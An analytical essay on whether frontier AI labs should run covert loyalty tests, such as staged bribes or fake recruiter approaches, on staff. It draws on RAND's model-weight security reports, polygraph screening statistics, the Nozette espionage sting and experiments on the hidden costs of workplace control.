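# How covert loyalty tests affect trust, retention and whistleblowing in research labs

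## What covert loyalty tests are and why AI labs might use them

In a covert loyalty test, an employer secretly stages an approach to an employee to see whether he or she would betray the employer. The approach may be a fake bribe, a fake request for secrets or a fake job offer that depends on a favour. Companies that develop the most capable AI models have a reason to consider such tests, because security advisers now urge them to prepare for foreign intelligence services that recruit staff. A single test costs little to run, but the people it deceives may trust the company less, leave sooner or keep quiet when they see something wrong.

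Suppose an AI company's security team secretly tests whether an engineer would sell access to the company's newest model. It hires an actor, who messages her claiming to recruit for an investment fund and meets her twice for coffee. At the second meeting he offers her $80,000 for the credentials to the system that stores the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. She may hand over the credentials, or she may turn him down and report him the same afternoon. She may also turn him down but tell nobody, because she is embarrassed at having met him at all.

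### How one test differs from another

The engineer who refuses the offer and keeps quiet passes a yield test, which scores whether employees accept, but fails a reporting test, which scores whether they report the approach. A company can teach people to report, and most would agree that it may expect them to. A yield test probes character under temptation, and the size of the offer partly determines how many people fail. If the actor offers two million dollars instead of 80,000, more people may accept, including some who would never have looked for a buyer.

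The company can choose people at random from everyone who has access to the weights, or it can run a sting, a staged approach to someone it has a specific reason to suspect, perhaps because of unexplained downloads. Random selection accuses no one in particular, but it deceives people the company has no reason to doubt. When the base rate, the share of people who would sell the weights, is as low as one engineer in several hundred, nearly all random approaches go to people who would not. A sting involves few people, and colleagues who hear of it later can at least see why the company did it.

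The test shows nothing if the engineer knows that the recruiter is an actor. The company can still tell staff in advance that it runs such tests. An employee who knows that any tempting offer may come from the security team has a reason to refuse it even if they are disloyal, so announcing the tests could deter people from accepting real offers. Unannounced tests deter nobody while they stay secret. They don't disturb working life until somebody finds out, and then staff learn about the tests and the secrecy at once.

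Covert loyalty tests also differ in what happens to people who fail. The company might dismiss an engineer who fails, cut off her access, or call the police. It might instead only require extra training, which makes the exercise more like a fire drill. Staff who know that failing can end a career have more at stake in how fairly the company designed the test, and more reason to resent it.

### What RAND asks of AI developers

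The advice to test staff appears in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by RAND, a US non-profit policy research organisation. The report sets out five security levels for companies that build frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. RAND ties each level to a kind of attacker and lists the measures it thinks a company would need. Security Level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. An insider is a person who misuses legitimate access to harm the organisation, whether acting alone or recruited or coerced by someone else. Security Level 4 (SL4) should stop most standard operations by the leading state services. RAND pictures such an operation as about 100 specialists spending a year and up to 10 million dollars on one target. Security Level 5 (SL5) concerns the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

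RAND's worry about staff is clearest in its estimates of how often an attack of a given kind would work against a given target. For bribes and similar persuasion, and also for extortion, it puts the chance of success at 20 per cent or less for amateurs and lone professionals, 60 to 80 per cent for syndicates and standard state operations, and above 80 per cent for top-priority state operations. Getting one's own candidate hired is harder, and only top-priority operations exceed 80 per cent. These figures are rounded averages of expert opinion, not measured rates, and most of the experts commented on a minority of the attacks. They do explain the direction of RAND's advice. RAND argues that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent software security remains exposed if someone with access can be bribed.

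The measures for staff start out mild. At SL2 the security team sends fake phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords, to find and educate employees who break the rules. At SL3 the company trains people to recognise an approach and tells them where to report it, and RAND would prefer that the security team also stage attacks to check whether employees report them. That is a reporting test, although RAND does not use the term, and the entry mentions no penalty for failing to report.

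Employees can see most of the other SL3 measures. The company runs background checks on everyone and puts people who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems through extensive screening every six months. It tells staff that it monitors their interactions with the weights, and it may warn them that it will aggressively prosecute tampering. To support training people to report worrying behaviour, RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking material from their employers. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest, but the figure does not measure how often they reported it.

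At SL4, everyone with access to the company's internal resources comes under rules like those the US government applies to handling classified data. People with direct access to the weights come under a scheme comparable to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the Department of Defense uses for nuclear weapons duties, with some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The SL4 measures also include "occasional employee integrity testing". RAND explains this measure in a single sentence, conceding that the predictive reliability of the different approaches is unclear but adding that at least some forms of testing deter misconduct.

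That sentence is weak support for a practice of this kind. RAND does not define integrity testing, which can mean either a questionnaire about honesty or a staged bribe. The remark about predictive reliability fits a questionnaire, since its scores can be compared with later theft. The word "occasional", and the entry's place among the measures for monitoring existing staff, fit a staged approach somewhat better. RAND also gives no note or source for its claim about deterrence, though the entries just above it have notes. This matters because deterrence is the only benefit RAND claims for the measure. If staged approaches do deter misconduct, they do so only where staff know the programme exists.

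RAND's entry names no developer that runs such tests. A company is unlikely to disclose a secret programme, so this omission is little evidence either way.

The group most worth testing could be small. At SL3, RAND would already allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights under a limit on output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Some of its experts wanted total access limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. At three approaches a month, a company would approach 100 people in under three years. In a group of that size, it is hard to imagine the second or third person approached not hearing about the first.

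How much weight the recommendation deserves depends partly on who supported it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats, and says that not all of them supported every recommendation. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each level above. The most controversial measures were those at SL4 and SL5 that they expected to substantially harm productivity, collaboration and culture. The disputes RAND describes concern other matters, such as the number of people with access, so it is not clear how the experts divided over integrity testing. Integrity testing also applies at SL5, because each level includes the measures of the levels below. The only measures SL5 adds are physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material.

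RAND returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which deals with protecting the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, so an engineer can pass some of it on in conversation without stealing any files. The report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for protection against the same five kinds of attacker.

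Their two highest levels reach far into private life. At ISL4 a company would run a surveillance programme on staff who handle critical insights, combining building-entry logs, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content and metadata of communications. Those with access to the most sensitive insights would disclose any relationship that could expose them to a conflict of interest or coercion. Staff would need approval for foreign travel, submit papers and posts for review when these might touch on sensitive work, and be screened when they leave secure rooms. People in highly privileged roles would rotate and take compulsory holidays, so that a stand-in could spot anything odd. Remote work would be allowed only from approved fixed locations. At ISL5, remote work on the insights would stop altogether, access to certain insights would require a government clearance or equivalent,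 and staff might have to live on or beside the site.

Neither level's measures include integrity testing. It can still apply, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build on the 2024 levels. A company first chooses a level for its weights and then adds measures for its insights. They allow a company to choose SL4 for weights and only ISL2 for insights, and that company would take on integrity testing but none of the travel rules.

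Both RAND reports recommend other kinds of deception. The 2024 list includes honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when opened, though many of the experts thought honeypots were ineffective. At ISL4, a company would circulate slightly altered versions of sensitive documents so that it could trace a leak to the person or group that received that version. These measures catch employees only if they open, leak or mishandle something, whereas in a covert loyalty test the company approaches someone who may have done nothing wrong and offers them a reason to break the rules.

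Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework descriptive because it sets out what protection against a given attacker would require and leaves each company to decide whether to seek it. Their experts overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence operations are primary risks. Experts who pressed for strong measures and those who stressed the high costs generally did not dispute each other's points, but they disagreed about whether the need for such measures justified the costs at a particular company.

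### What the tests put at risk

These security measures depend heavily on employees reporting problems. RAND's SL3 calls for a programme through which anyone can easily report a security risk to the leadership. SL4 also requires clear instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior company official is involved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reporting channels and whistleblower protection at ISL2, well below the level at which staff surveillance begins. A test that made people less willing to report would weaken defences that RAND calls for at a lower security level than testing.

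Felt trust is an employee's belief that their employer trusts them, and perceived distrust is the belief that it doesn't. Employees may feel distrusted even when managers have full confidence in them, for example if a company tests its engineers only because a security framework requires it. Psychological safety is the shared belief that people can speak up, admit errors or disagree without being punished. The engineer who met the fake recruiter twice needs some of it before she can report the meetings to the security office.

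Retention is an employer's success in keeping the staff it wants to keep. The total number of departures is an incomplete measure of it, because losing three people who understand a training system may hurt more than losing thirty others. Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. Reporting tests reward some of the same conduct, but practice at reporting a stranger who offers a bribe does not necessarily make staff braver about reporting their own managers, since the first helps the company and the second may embarrass it. The concern for whistleblowing is a chilling effect, in which people refrain from a legitimate act because they fear its consequences.

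### Why the evidence is indirect

No known study directly examines covert loyalty tests in research labs. Evidence on how such tests affect trust, retention and whistleblowing therefore has to come from related situations, and how closely those situations resemble a lab test matters as much as what researchers found in them.

Experiments on control come closest to showing cause and effect. Researchers impose a rule or a check on some participants but not others, then compare how hard they work. Economists use this method to look for the hidden cost of control, the effort or goodwill that people withdraw because somebody controls them. However, the participants usually know about the control, work on small tasks for small sums, and have no career to lose. Research on electronic monitoring, the use of technology to record and analyse what employees do at work, deals with real jobs and real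 employers. But monitoring tends to be continuous and at least partly visible, while a loyalty test is rare, hidden and personal, so an employee may tolerate one and take lasting offence at the other.

US weapons laboratories are the closest historical match to AI labs in people and stakes. They employ scientists with scarce skills, hold secrets that foreign states want, and have screened staff for loyalty, in one period with polygraphs. Unlike a covert test, a polygraph involves no deception about whether a test is taking place. Whistleblower cases in government and the nuclear industry show how people behave when they believe their employer may be watching or may retaliate, but these cases are a biased sample because the public seldom hears about people who stayed quiet.

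## What a covert test can add to security

A company may run covert tests to catch insiders, to deter staff from taking real offers, or to measure how staff respond to an offer from a stranger. A programme that serves one of these aims may do little for the others. For instance, staff must know about the tests to be deterred by them, but they must suspect nothing if the company wants to measure their ordinary behaviour.

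### Catching insiders

Very few employees betray their employer, and this limits how well any test can pick them out. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gave an example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), its review of the polygraph, an instrument that records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. The test had an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1, and the council thought that real polygraph screening did worse. Whoever runs the test can choose how strong a response counts as failing, and the council worked out the results for two choices.

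| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80 per cent of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to keep false alarms low | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first threshold, 1,606 people fail, and investigators have to find the eight spies among them. With the second, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access.

More accurate tests help less than one might expect. The National Research Council calculated how many loyal people would fail for each spy caught. This number depended far more on the proportion of spies among those tested than on the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold. It was about 1,000 times higher when one employee in 1,000 was a security risk than when half were. The council warned against taking the exact figures literally, because they came from a simple statistical model, but it expected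 the same pattern from any test of similar accuracy.

A fake bribe would probably produce fewer false alarms than a polygraph. Honest people can fail a polygraph because they are anxious, but anxiety rarely makes people hand over credentials. If only one loyal employee in 200 accepted the offer, the test would still catch about five loyal people in a company of 1,000 with one insider working for a foreign service. Even if the insider also accepted, five of the six people caught would have no connection to a foreign service.

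A reporting test is much worse at finding insiders, because loyal people may also keep quiet if they are embarrassed, busy or unsure whether the conversation meant anything. If 400 of 1,000 people tested say nothing, the company can't tell from the test which of them, if any, are insiders.

An insider who already works for a foreign service may well pass the test. The service is paying them, so they gain little by also selling information to a stranger. Their safest response is to report the stranger, which also makes them look loyal. RAND describes capable states that train people before they apply for sensitive jobs, and that training probably covers unexpected offers of cash.

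Other insiders don't want cash. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking US Department of Defense material and found that ideology was the second most common motive, after money. Ana Montes, one of RAND's examples, spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. Cuba recruited her because she opposed US policy in Central America. A recruiter can also pose as anyone and fit the story to the target. RAND suggests that an employee who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might hear about a scheme that will supposedly slow it down. A covert test in which an actor offers everyone $80,000 covers only one of the stories a recruiter could use.

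Even an imperfect test might be worth having if a single insider can do enormous damage. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 report, doubted that the head of any frontier lab could name 50 employees and be 98 per cent sure of each. If such a group existed and all 50 could read the weights, the chance that nobody would steal them would be 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves an almost two-thirds chance of a theft. The 98 per cent is Nevo's illustration, and the calculation assumes that each person's conduct is independent of the others'.

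His arithmetic can be extended to covert tests. Suppose a test exposes half of the people who would steal, and anyone who fails loses access. Each of 50 people who passed then has about a 1 in 99 chance of being a would-be thief, instead of 1 in 50, and the chance of a leak falls from 64 to 40 per cent. If the test exposes only a tenth of would-be thieves, the chance of a leak falls only to 60 per cent. The company would struggle to learn which figure was closer to the truth, because it rarely finds out who would have stolen. If it instead cut the number of people with access from 50 to 20 and tested nobody, the chance of a leak would fall to 33 per cent.

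### How a yield test can induce a lapse

A yield test tempts someone to betray the lab and records whether they do, so it can produce a betrayal by someone no adversary would have approached. A polygraph examiner may wrongly conclude that someone is a spy, but the examination does not give anyone a reason to become one.

Suppose 20 people in a company of 1,000 would accept the fake offer, and foreign services will approach 50 employees over the next few years. If those services chose their targets at random, they would reach one of the 20 on average. A company that tested everyone and dismissed those who accepted would therefore lose about 19 people whom no foreign service would have approached.

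RAND says that real recruiters often begin by looking for people with access who are vulnerable or influential in some way, rather than choosing at random, so they might reach five or ten of the 20. A security chief could also argue that an engineer who would sell the weights is dangerous whether or not a buyer turns up, and that the company is entitled to find out before one does. That argument is reasonable for the few people who can copy the weights, since one theft could be irreversible. It is much weaker for the rest of the staff, and it more easily justifies moving somebody to less sensitive work than dismissing them.

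The argument also depends on how closely the test offer resembles a real one. Nevo put the value of the weights at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a state that wanted them badly could pay an engineer far more than $80,000. A company learns little from a modest offer about how its staff would respond to such a state, but if it offers several million, it may dismiss people who would have turned down every offer they were likely to receive.

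A lapse is also hard to interpret. Some people who accept would have reported the offer to security the next morning. Others might hand over credentials they know don't work, or play along because they are frightened of the person making the offer. The polygraph committee faced a similar ambiguity. It noted that medicine uses imperfect screening tests, but only occasionally for very rare conditions, and then only when the test is far more accurate or a better follow-up test exists for people who test positive. It knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph, so it advised agencies that insisted on polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The same advice would suit a company whose engineer accepts a staged offer.

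### Measuring a workforce

A company might accept that a covert test will catch nobody and still want to use one to estimate how many of its staff would betray it. If it approached a random sample and everyone refused, that would be much weaker evidence of a loyal staff than it seems.

Suppose a share p of the staff would accept the offer. The chance that n people picked at random all refuse is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they do all refuse, the largest share that the results still allow at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. That value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

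If the company runs 60 tests and nobody accepts, the upper bound on the share of employees who would accept is about 5 per cent. If one employee in 20 would take the money, all 60 would still refuse 4.6 per cent of the time. In a staff of 1,000, the company cannot rule out that 50 people would accept. If one of the 60 accepts, the bound rises to nearly 8 per cent. The company would need about 300 tests with no acceptances to lower the bound to 1 per cent, and 3,000 to lower it to one in 1,000, which is three times the number of employees.

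The calculation is different for a small group because each test covers a larger share of it. If 50 people can reach the weights and the company tests 30 of them and none accepts, it still cannot rule out, at the same level of confidence, that three of the other 20 would say yes. Testing all 50 would remove that uncertainty, but the company would then know only how each person responded to one offer on one day.

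These bounds assume that nobody expects the test. Staff talk, especially about something as odd as a stranger offering cash for a password, and once they have, a refusal may show only that an engineer has heard the rumour. If word gets round after the tenth approach, another 50 approaches would add little evidence. Ten refusals are compatible with an acceptance rate as high as about 26 per cent.

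Spacing out the approaches would help keep them secret, but at three a month, 60 tests would take 20 months, during which people join, leave and change their minds.

Real recruitment is also slow, so a quick test imitates it poorly. In RAND's account, a recruiter often enters through a professional relationship, perhaps after meeting the target at a conference, and gives a false name and purpose. The target may never see a payment as a bribe if, for example, it is presented as a fee for trying out a new product. Some recruiters ask an employee for a small favour that breaks a rule, such as copying one file, and later threaten to expose them unless they keep cooperating. To learn how staff would cope with this, a security team would have to befriend each of them over months. A test in which an actor offers money at the second meeting mostly measures whether engineers can resist a clumsy approach.

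Good results can also weaken security. The council worried that overconfidence in the polygraph would lead agencies to relax other precautions, such as periodic reinvestigation of staff and everyday vigilance. A board that hears of 60 clean tests might likewise feel less need to pay for tighter access controls.

Testing whether staff report a fake recruiter suits measurement far better than testing whether they accept the offer. Acceptance is rare, so a small sample gives little information about it, but failure to report is probably common. If 30 of 60 employees report the recruiter, the company can estimate that between 37 and 63 per cent of its staff would do so, which is a wide but useful range. If the company then improves its training and 45 of the next 60 report, the rise from 50 to 75 per cent is too large to attribute to chance. The rise may still reflect gossip about the tests,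 but that is a smaller problem here because the company wants staff to report strangers whatever their reason. Phishing drills work in much the same way.

### Deterring staff from accepting offers

The strongest support for RAND's unsourced claim about deterrence comes from research on the polygraph. The National Research Council found the polygraph too inaccurate for screening employees, but still thought screening was likely to have some value as a deterrent. It based this on field reports and what it called indirect scientific evidence. An inaccurate test can deter employees as long as they think it might expose them.

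The National Research Council also considered "friendly" thresholds, which are so lenient that hardly anybody fails and a spy would probably pass. Programmes that used them, including the Department of Energy's, appeared to lead to few findings that an employee had lied about a serious breach. The council thought they might still deter spies if employees were unsure where the threshold lay. If everyone knew that nobody ever failed, much of the effect would disappear. A company that announces covert tests would likewise need staff to believe that people do get caught, and over several years it might have to say something about those who had been.

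None of this is a measurement. The council did not count thefts that polygraphs had prevented, and it was judging a test that employees know they are taking. The effect would probably be very hard to measure in a research lab. If one employee in 1,000 tried to steal secrets each year and announced tests halved that rate, a researcher would have to follow nearly 50,000 tested employees and as many untested ones for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Integrity stings in policing and finance may be easier to study because the misconduct they target is presumably more common, but a result about petty theft might not apply to an engineer considering an offer from a foreign state.

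There is still good theoretical reason to expect covert tests to deter some employees. Insiders are rare, which makes them hard to catch, but it also means that a small number of fake approaches can outnumber the real ones. If foreign services approach four employees a year and the security team approaches 36, an employee who receives an offer should assume a 90% chance that it is fake. Even with only 12 fake approaches a year, the chance would be 75%, and very few people would hand over credentials at those odds.

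However, a recruiter who knows about the programme can spend longer on the relationship than any security team would, or avoid making anything that looks like an offer, for example by paying the employee to try out a product. Employees who are being blackmailed may fear exposure by the blackmailer more than they fear a test. The programme also does little about people who steal on their own initiative and look for a buyer afterwards, though they may wonder whether the buyer is a tester.

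Deterrence also depends on whether employees report offers they think are fake. Some may not, because they assume the security office already knows. A company can reduce this risk by telling staff to report every approach, including suspected tests.

### Staged approaches to suspects

The objections to random testing are much weaker when there is already evidence against someone. The National Research Council compared the same polygraph test in two settings, using an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of those who lie. If investigators put the chance of guilt at 50 per cent before the test, someone who fails has an 81 per cent chance of being guilty. If a whole workforce takes the test and one person in 1,000 is a security risk, someone who fails has a 0.4 per cent chance of being a security risk.

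A failed test is more useful when investigators already have some grounds for suspicion, even modest ones. By the same calculation, if unexplained downloads raise the chance that an engineer is stealing to one in ten, failing the test raises it to about one in three. That is too low to justify dismissing the engineer but high enough to justify a careful look at what they have been copying.

The case of Stewart Nozette shows that evidence can come before a staged approach. Nozette was a planetary scientist who had worked at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and on the White House's National Space Council. According to the Department of Justice's *Noted Scientist Sentenced to 13-Year Prison Term for Attempted Espionage* (2012), NASA's inspector general began investigating him for fraud in 2006. He had used a non-profit he ran to claim more than $265,000 from government agencies under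 false pretences. The inquiry led investigators to suspect that he had also misused government information.

On 3 September 2009 an undercover FBI employee telephoned Nozette and claimed to work for Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Nozette said the same day that he would supply classified information for money and a passport from a country without extradition to the United States. Over the following weeks he collected $10,000 in cash from drop-off sites and handed over secret and top secret material, some of it about satellites and early-warning systems. At a last meeting on 19 October he pressed for larger payments, and agents arrested him soon afterwards. He pleaded guilty to attempted espionage in 2011, and in 2012 a judge sentenced him to 13 years for that offence, fraud and tax evasion.

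The prosecutors did not allege that Israel had done anything wrong, so the charges do not show that a real foreign service had ever approached Nozette. *Nozette Was Manipulated by FBI, His Attorneys Say* (2012), published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports his lawyers' claim that the FBI manipulated him. Prior suspicion therefore does not settle whether a staged approach has revealed a crime or produced one. By the prosecutors' account, Nozette named his terms on the first day and later asked for more, which makes manipulation harder to believe.

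Random tests of current staff would probably have missed him. He held security clearances from 1989 until 2006, about three years before the call, and he sold knowledge he had kept. The FBI found him because accountants and inspectors had already examined his affairs.

The retired FBI agent Steve Kelly (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*, objected to testing randomly chosen employees to see whether they would sell secrets. He said this would be highly unusual and that investigators would generally need reasonable suspicion first. One reason he gave was entrapment, meaning that a sting might induce people to do something they were not otherwise inclined to do. He also pointed out that stings are costly and that employees have constitutional rights, unlike the computer systems that security teams attack to test them.

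Only part of this objection applies to private companies. The US Constitution mainly restrains the government, and entrapment is a defence in a criminal trial, so neither would necessarily stop an AI developer from staging an approach and dismissing those who accepted. The company's own conduct might complicate a case it wanted to hand to prosecutors. But Kelly's concern about inducement applies in full, because the temptation is the same whether the actor works for the FBI or for the engineer's employer.

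A company that waits for evidence before running a covert test might run only one in several years, so it can ask a senior executive or an outside lawyer to approve each one. But it has to notice the evidence first.

### What already exposes insiders

Colleagues often notice warning signs before an arrest. Jaros and colleagues collected public information about the 83 offenders, who were all arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. In 32 of the cases, or 39 per cent, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest, which is the source of RAND's figure of almost 40 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the offenders had talked about what they were doing to someone who was neither an accomplice nor the person receiving the material. Of the 83, 65 had shown at least one of ten warning signs that the researchers took from methods for preventing violence.

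These figures could be too low or too high. Public records were incomplete, so colleagues may have noticed more than the researchers could find. But an employee who arouses no suspicion is less likely to be caught, and so less likely to appear in the study. The researchers also counted sting operations among the ways an offender might have become involved, so the 83 may include people whose only buyer was a government agent.

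A more serious limitation is that the study has no comparison group of loyal employees. People who are getting divorced, arguing with their managers or working strange hours may also worry their colleagues, and nearly all of them are innocent because malicious insiders are rare. A company that encouraged staff to report such behavior would get many false alarms, but it could easily check most of them by looking at access logs or asking a manager, without deceiving anybody. Only the few that remained unexplained might call for something more intrusive, such as a staged approach.

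The warning signs also give an employer a chance to step in before anything happens. Jaros and colleagues assume that people rarely join an organisation intending to harm it and that they change over time, often after a setback at work such as a demotion. They recommend teaching managers who issue disciplinary notices how to calm conflicts, and more research on how to bring people back into the workforce after serious discipline. A yield test would instead offer money to an employee with a grievance when they were most likely to take it.

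Offenders most often carried material out of a secure building, usually in something like a bag or briefcase. The researchers therefore also recommended reducing the number of places where staff could print or copy critical files, and conducting random physical inspections where possible. For model weights, RAND's limits on who can copy them and how much data can leave the system serve a similar purpose. Measures like these also work against an employee who would refuse any stranger's money but steal for his own reasons.

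## Experiments on how people respond to being controlled and watched

Nearly every employee a company checks for disloyalty is loyal, so the harm from checking depends on how loyal people react to it. In experiments on control, some participants worked more carefully or cheated less, while others put in less effort, turned up late or broke rules. The results help show when control helps and when it backfires.

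### Why control can help or backfire

In the simplest theory, control works because workers take more care when careless work may reduce their pay, especially if the penalty is large or a check is likely. Economists call this the disciplining effect, and anyone who expects covert loyalty tests to deter theft relies on the same logic. Even in this theory, control can hurt an employer, because workers may shift effort from unchecked tasks to checked ones.

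The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that control can also damage loyalty. Many people do more than their contract requires because they care about their employer's interests. If they take monitoring as a sign of distrust, they may care less and do less. On this view, the checking itself offends people, so a light check may offend them as much as a strict one while giving them much less reason to behave.

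*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (Belot and Schröder, 2013) compared Frey's explanation with two others, in which workers learn something from the control. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed that workers may take a check as a sign that the task is difficult and put in less effort. Dirk Sliwka proposed that a check may lead workers to think that their colleagues often misbehave, in which case those who like to do as others do may misbehave too. If Sliwka is right, staff at a company that announces covert loyalty tests may conclude that management thinks many of their colleagues would sell the weights. The company could reduce this risk by explaining that foreign recruiters are active, a reason for the tests that doesn't reflect on the staff.

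Control can also make it harder for managers to learn whom they can trust. Suppose a manager believes that 95 of her 100 engineers are trustworthy, and that trustworthy engineers never misbehave. If she watches everyone so closely that the other five behave well too, she should still be only 95 per cent sure of each engineer after a year of clean records. If she stops watching, and each of the five then has a 50 per cent chance each month of doing something she later discovers, she can be 99.7 per cent sure of an engineer after four clean months. A manager who never stops watching cannot gain this confidence, and may credit the watching for good behaviour that she would have seen anyway.

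A secret yield test avoids this problem, because an engineer who turns down what he believes is a real bribe gives some evidence of his character. The company loses most of this advantage once it announces the tests.

Control might change even people who don't resent it. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) argue that when employees know they are being monitored, they subconsciously feel less responsible for their own conduct and then do things they would otherwise consider immoral. An engineer could accept that the company has good reasons for its checks and still start leaving security to the people who run them.

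### Setting a minimum

Much of the laboratory research builds on a game from *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), which tested whether control reduces people's willingness to help. One player, the principal, acts as an employer, and the other, the agent, acts as a worker. The principal first decides whether to set a minimum level of performance or leave the agent free to choose. The agent sees this decision and then chooses how much to do, knowing that anything he does benefits the principal at his own expense.

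In the experiment, most agents did less when the principal controlled them by imposing a minimum. An agent who cared only about money would do nothing if he were free and exactly the minimum if he were not, so a principal who expected such an agent would always impose the minimum. Kosfeld and Falk asked the participants how they felt about control, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust.

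The effect of control on the principals' earnings did not steadily rise or fall as control tightened. As a hypothetical example, suppose a third of agents are selfish and give only what they must. The rest would give 30 units freely, but once the principal sets a minimum, they give 20 or the minimum, whichever is higher.

| Minimum | Selfish agents give | Other agents give | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
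| None | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 5 units | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 25 units | 25 | 25 | 25 |

With a minimum of 5 units, the principal gains a little from the selfish agents but loses more from the others. With a minimum of 25, the principal does better than with no control. Weak control can be the worst choice, because it offends people and secures little in return.

As a rough rule, the same reasoning implies that a security measure is worthwhile if s × D is greater than (1 − s) × c, where s is the share of staff who are insiders, D is the average loss the measure prevents per insider, and c is the value of the goodwill each loyal employee withdraws. If one employee in 1,000 is an insider, the measure must prevent an average loss of more than 999 × c per insider.

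However, D could be enormous. Suppose a theft of the weights would cost the company $200 million, and every insider who tried would succeed if nothing stopped him. If covert tests prevented half of the thefts, the benefit would average $100,000 per employee, far more than most people's annoyance would cost. If they prevented one theft in 100, the benefit would average $2,000, and a few resignations among senior researchers could cancel it. The experiments therefore cannot show whether control is worthwhile in a lab, even if they show that people resent it. Besides lost effort, c includes any drop in people's willingness to report problems.

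The results of Kosfeld and Falk have held up in part. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment four times, added an extension, and reported in 2012 that they had largely confirmed that control has hidden costs. However, these costs were usually too small to cancel what the principal, who plays the employer's role, gained by imposing a minimum. FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

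Other experiments changed the relationship between the players. When the minimum applied to both the principal and the agent, the hidden cost disappeared. When players had informal agreements and set a minimum together, it often did not reduce effort. These results suggest that people object less to a limit on their behaviour than to somebody imposing one on them alone. A company planning covert tests could include its executives among the people whom actors may approach, and could ask staff who work with the weights to agree to the programme in advance. The burden would still not be quite equal, because whoever ran the tests would know when they were coming. An attempted bribe from a stranger is also much more unpleasant than an agreed minimum.

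Distance between the players seems to matter too. Frey expected control to do more harm where employer and worker have a personal relationship, and economists who ran the game online and in a laboratory found that control worked better online. In another version, experimenters first divided participants into groups. Agents gave more to principals from their own group, but control could still reduce what they gave. Researchers at a frontier developer often know their managers well, and many joined because they believe in what the company is doing. They probably give their employer more than they have to, so they could withdraw more if they felt controlled.

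### Mistakes, lateness and stolen coins

A worker who resents control may show it in a part of the job that nobody controls. Belot and Schröder tested this by hiring students for a task in which the students could be careless, late or dishonest. Each of the 91 students took home four boxes containing 780 euro coins, worth €114.70, and recorded the value and country of every coin. They chose a time the next afternoon to return the boxes. The job took most of them about two hours and paid €20.

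The researchers paid one group in full when they returned the coins, without checking anyone's work. They told the second group that they would check one of the four boxes and deduct €1 if it contained more than ten mistakes. For the third group, the deduction was €15 for more than two mistakes.

| | No check | Check, €1 penalty | Check, €15 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 | 30 | 31 |
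| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Students with ten or more mistakes | 23% | 30% | 16% |
| Average delay in returning the coins | 0.8 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| Students who stole coins | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The light check did not improve the work, and students in both checked groups were about 35 percentage points more likely to return the coins late than unchecked students. Belot and Schröder concluded that the students were punishing the researchers for distrusting them, and that they chose lateness because it carried no penalty, whereas careless work could cost them money and theft is a crime. It made little difference whether the penalty was €1 or €15, which fits Frey's idea that people react to the distrust and not to the money at stake. Harder work does not seem to explain the lateness. The groups reported similar working times, and the difference in lateness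 remained when the researchers allowed for time spent and mistakes made.

Another plausible explanation is that the students who were late minded the inconvenience of collecting their pay more than the distrust. Students in both checked groups received part of their pay later, usually the next day, so anyone who wanted all of it had to make a second trip. Belot and Schröder mention this extra burden, which was the same for both groups. The delays were small in any case, averaging less than ten minutes even with the strict check.

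The evidence that strict checks improved the work is also weaker than it looks. Belot and Schröder report a 40 per cent reduction in mistakes, but the averages in their table show a reduction of about a third, as does their regression once its coefficient is converted from a logarithmic scale. The regression also assumes that the variance of the number of mistakes, a measure of how widely students differed, equals the average, but among the unchecked students it was about 26 times the average. In a plain comparison, the strictly checked group made 3.3 fewer mistakes per student, with a standard error of about 3.6, so chance could easily have produced the difference.

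The boxes were also a covert test of honesty, because the researchers counted the coins afterwards. Nine of the 91 students had stolen some. They mostly took coins that were rare in Germany, including 50-cent coins from the Vatican that sold for €3 online. Twelve coins with a total face value of €1.53 were missing, and the thieves had swapped two others for ordinary coins of the same value.

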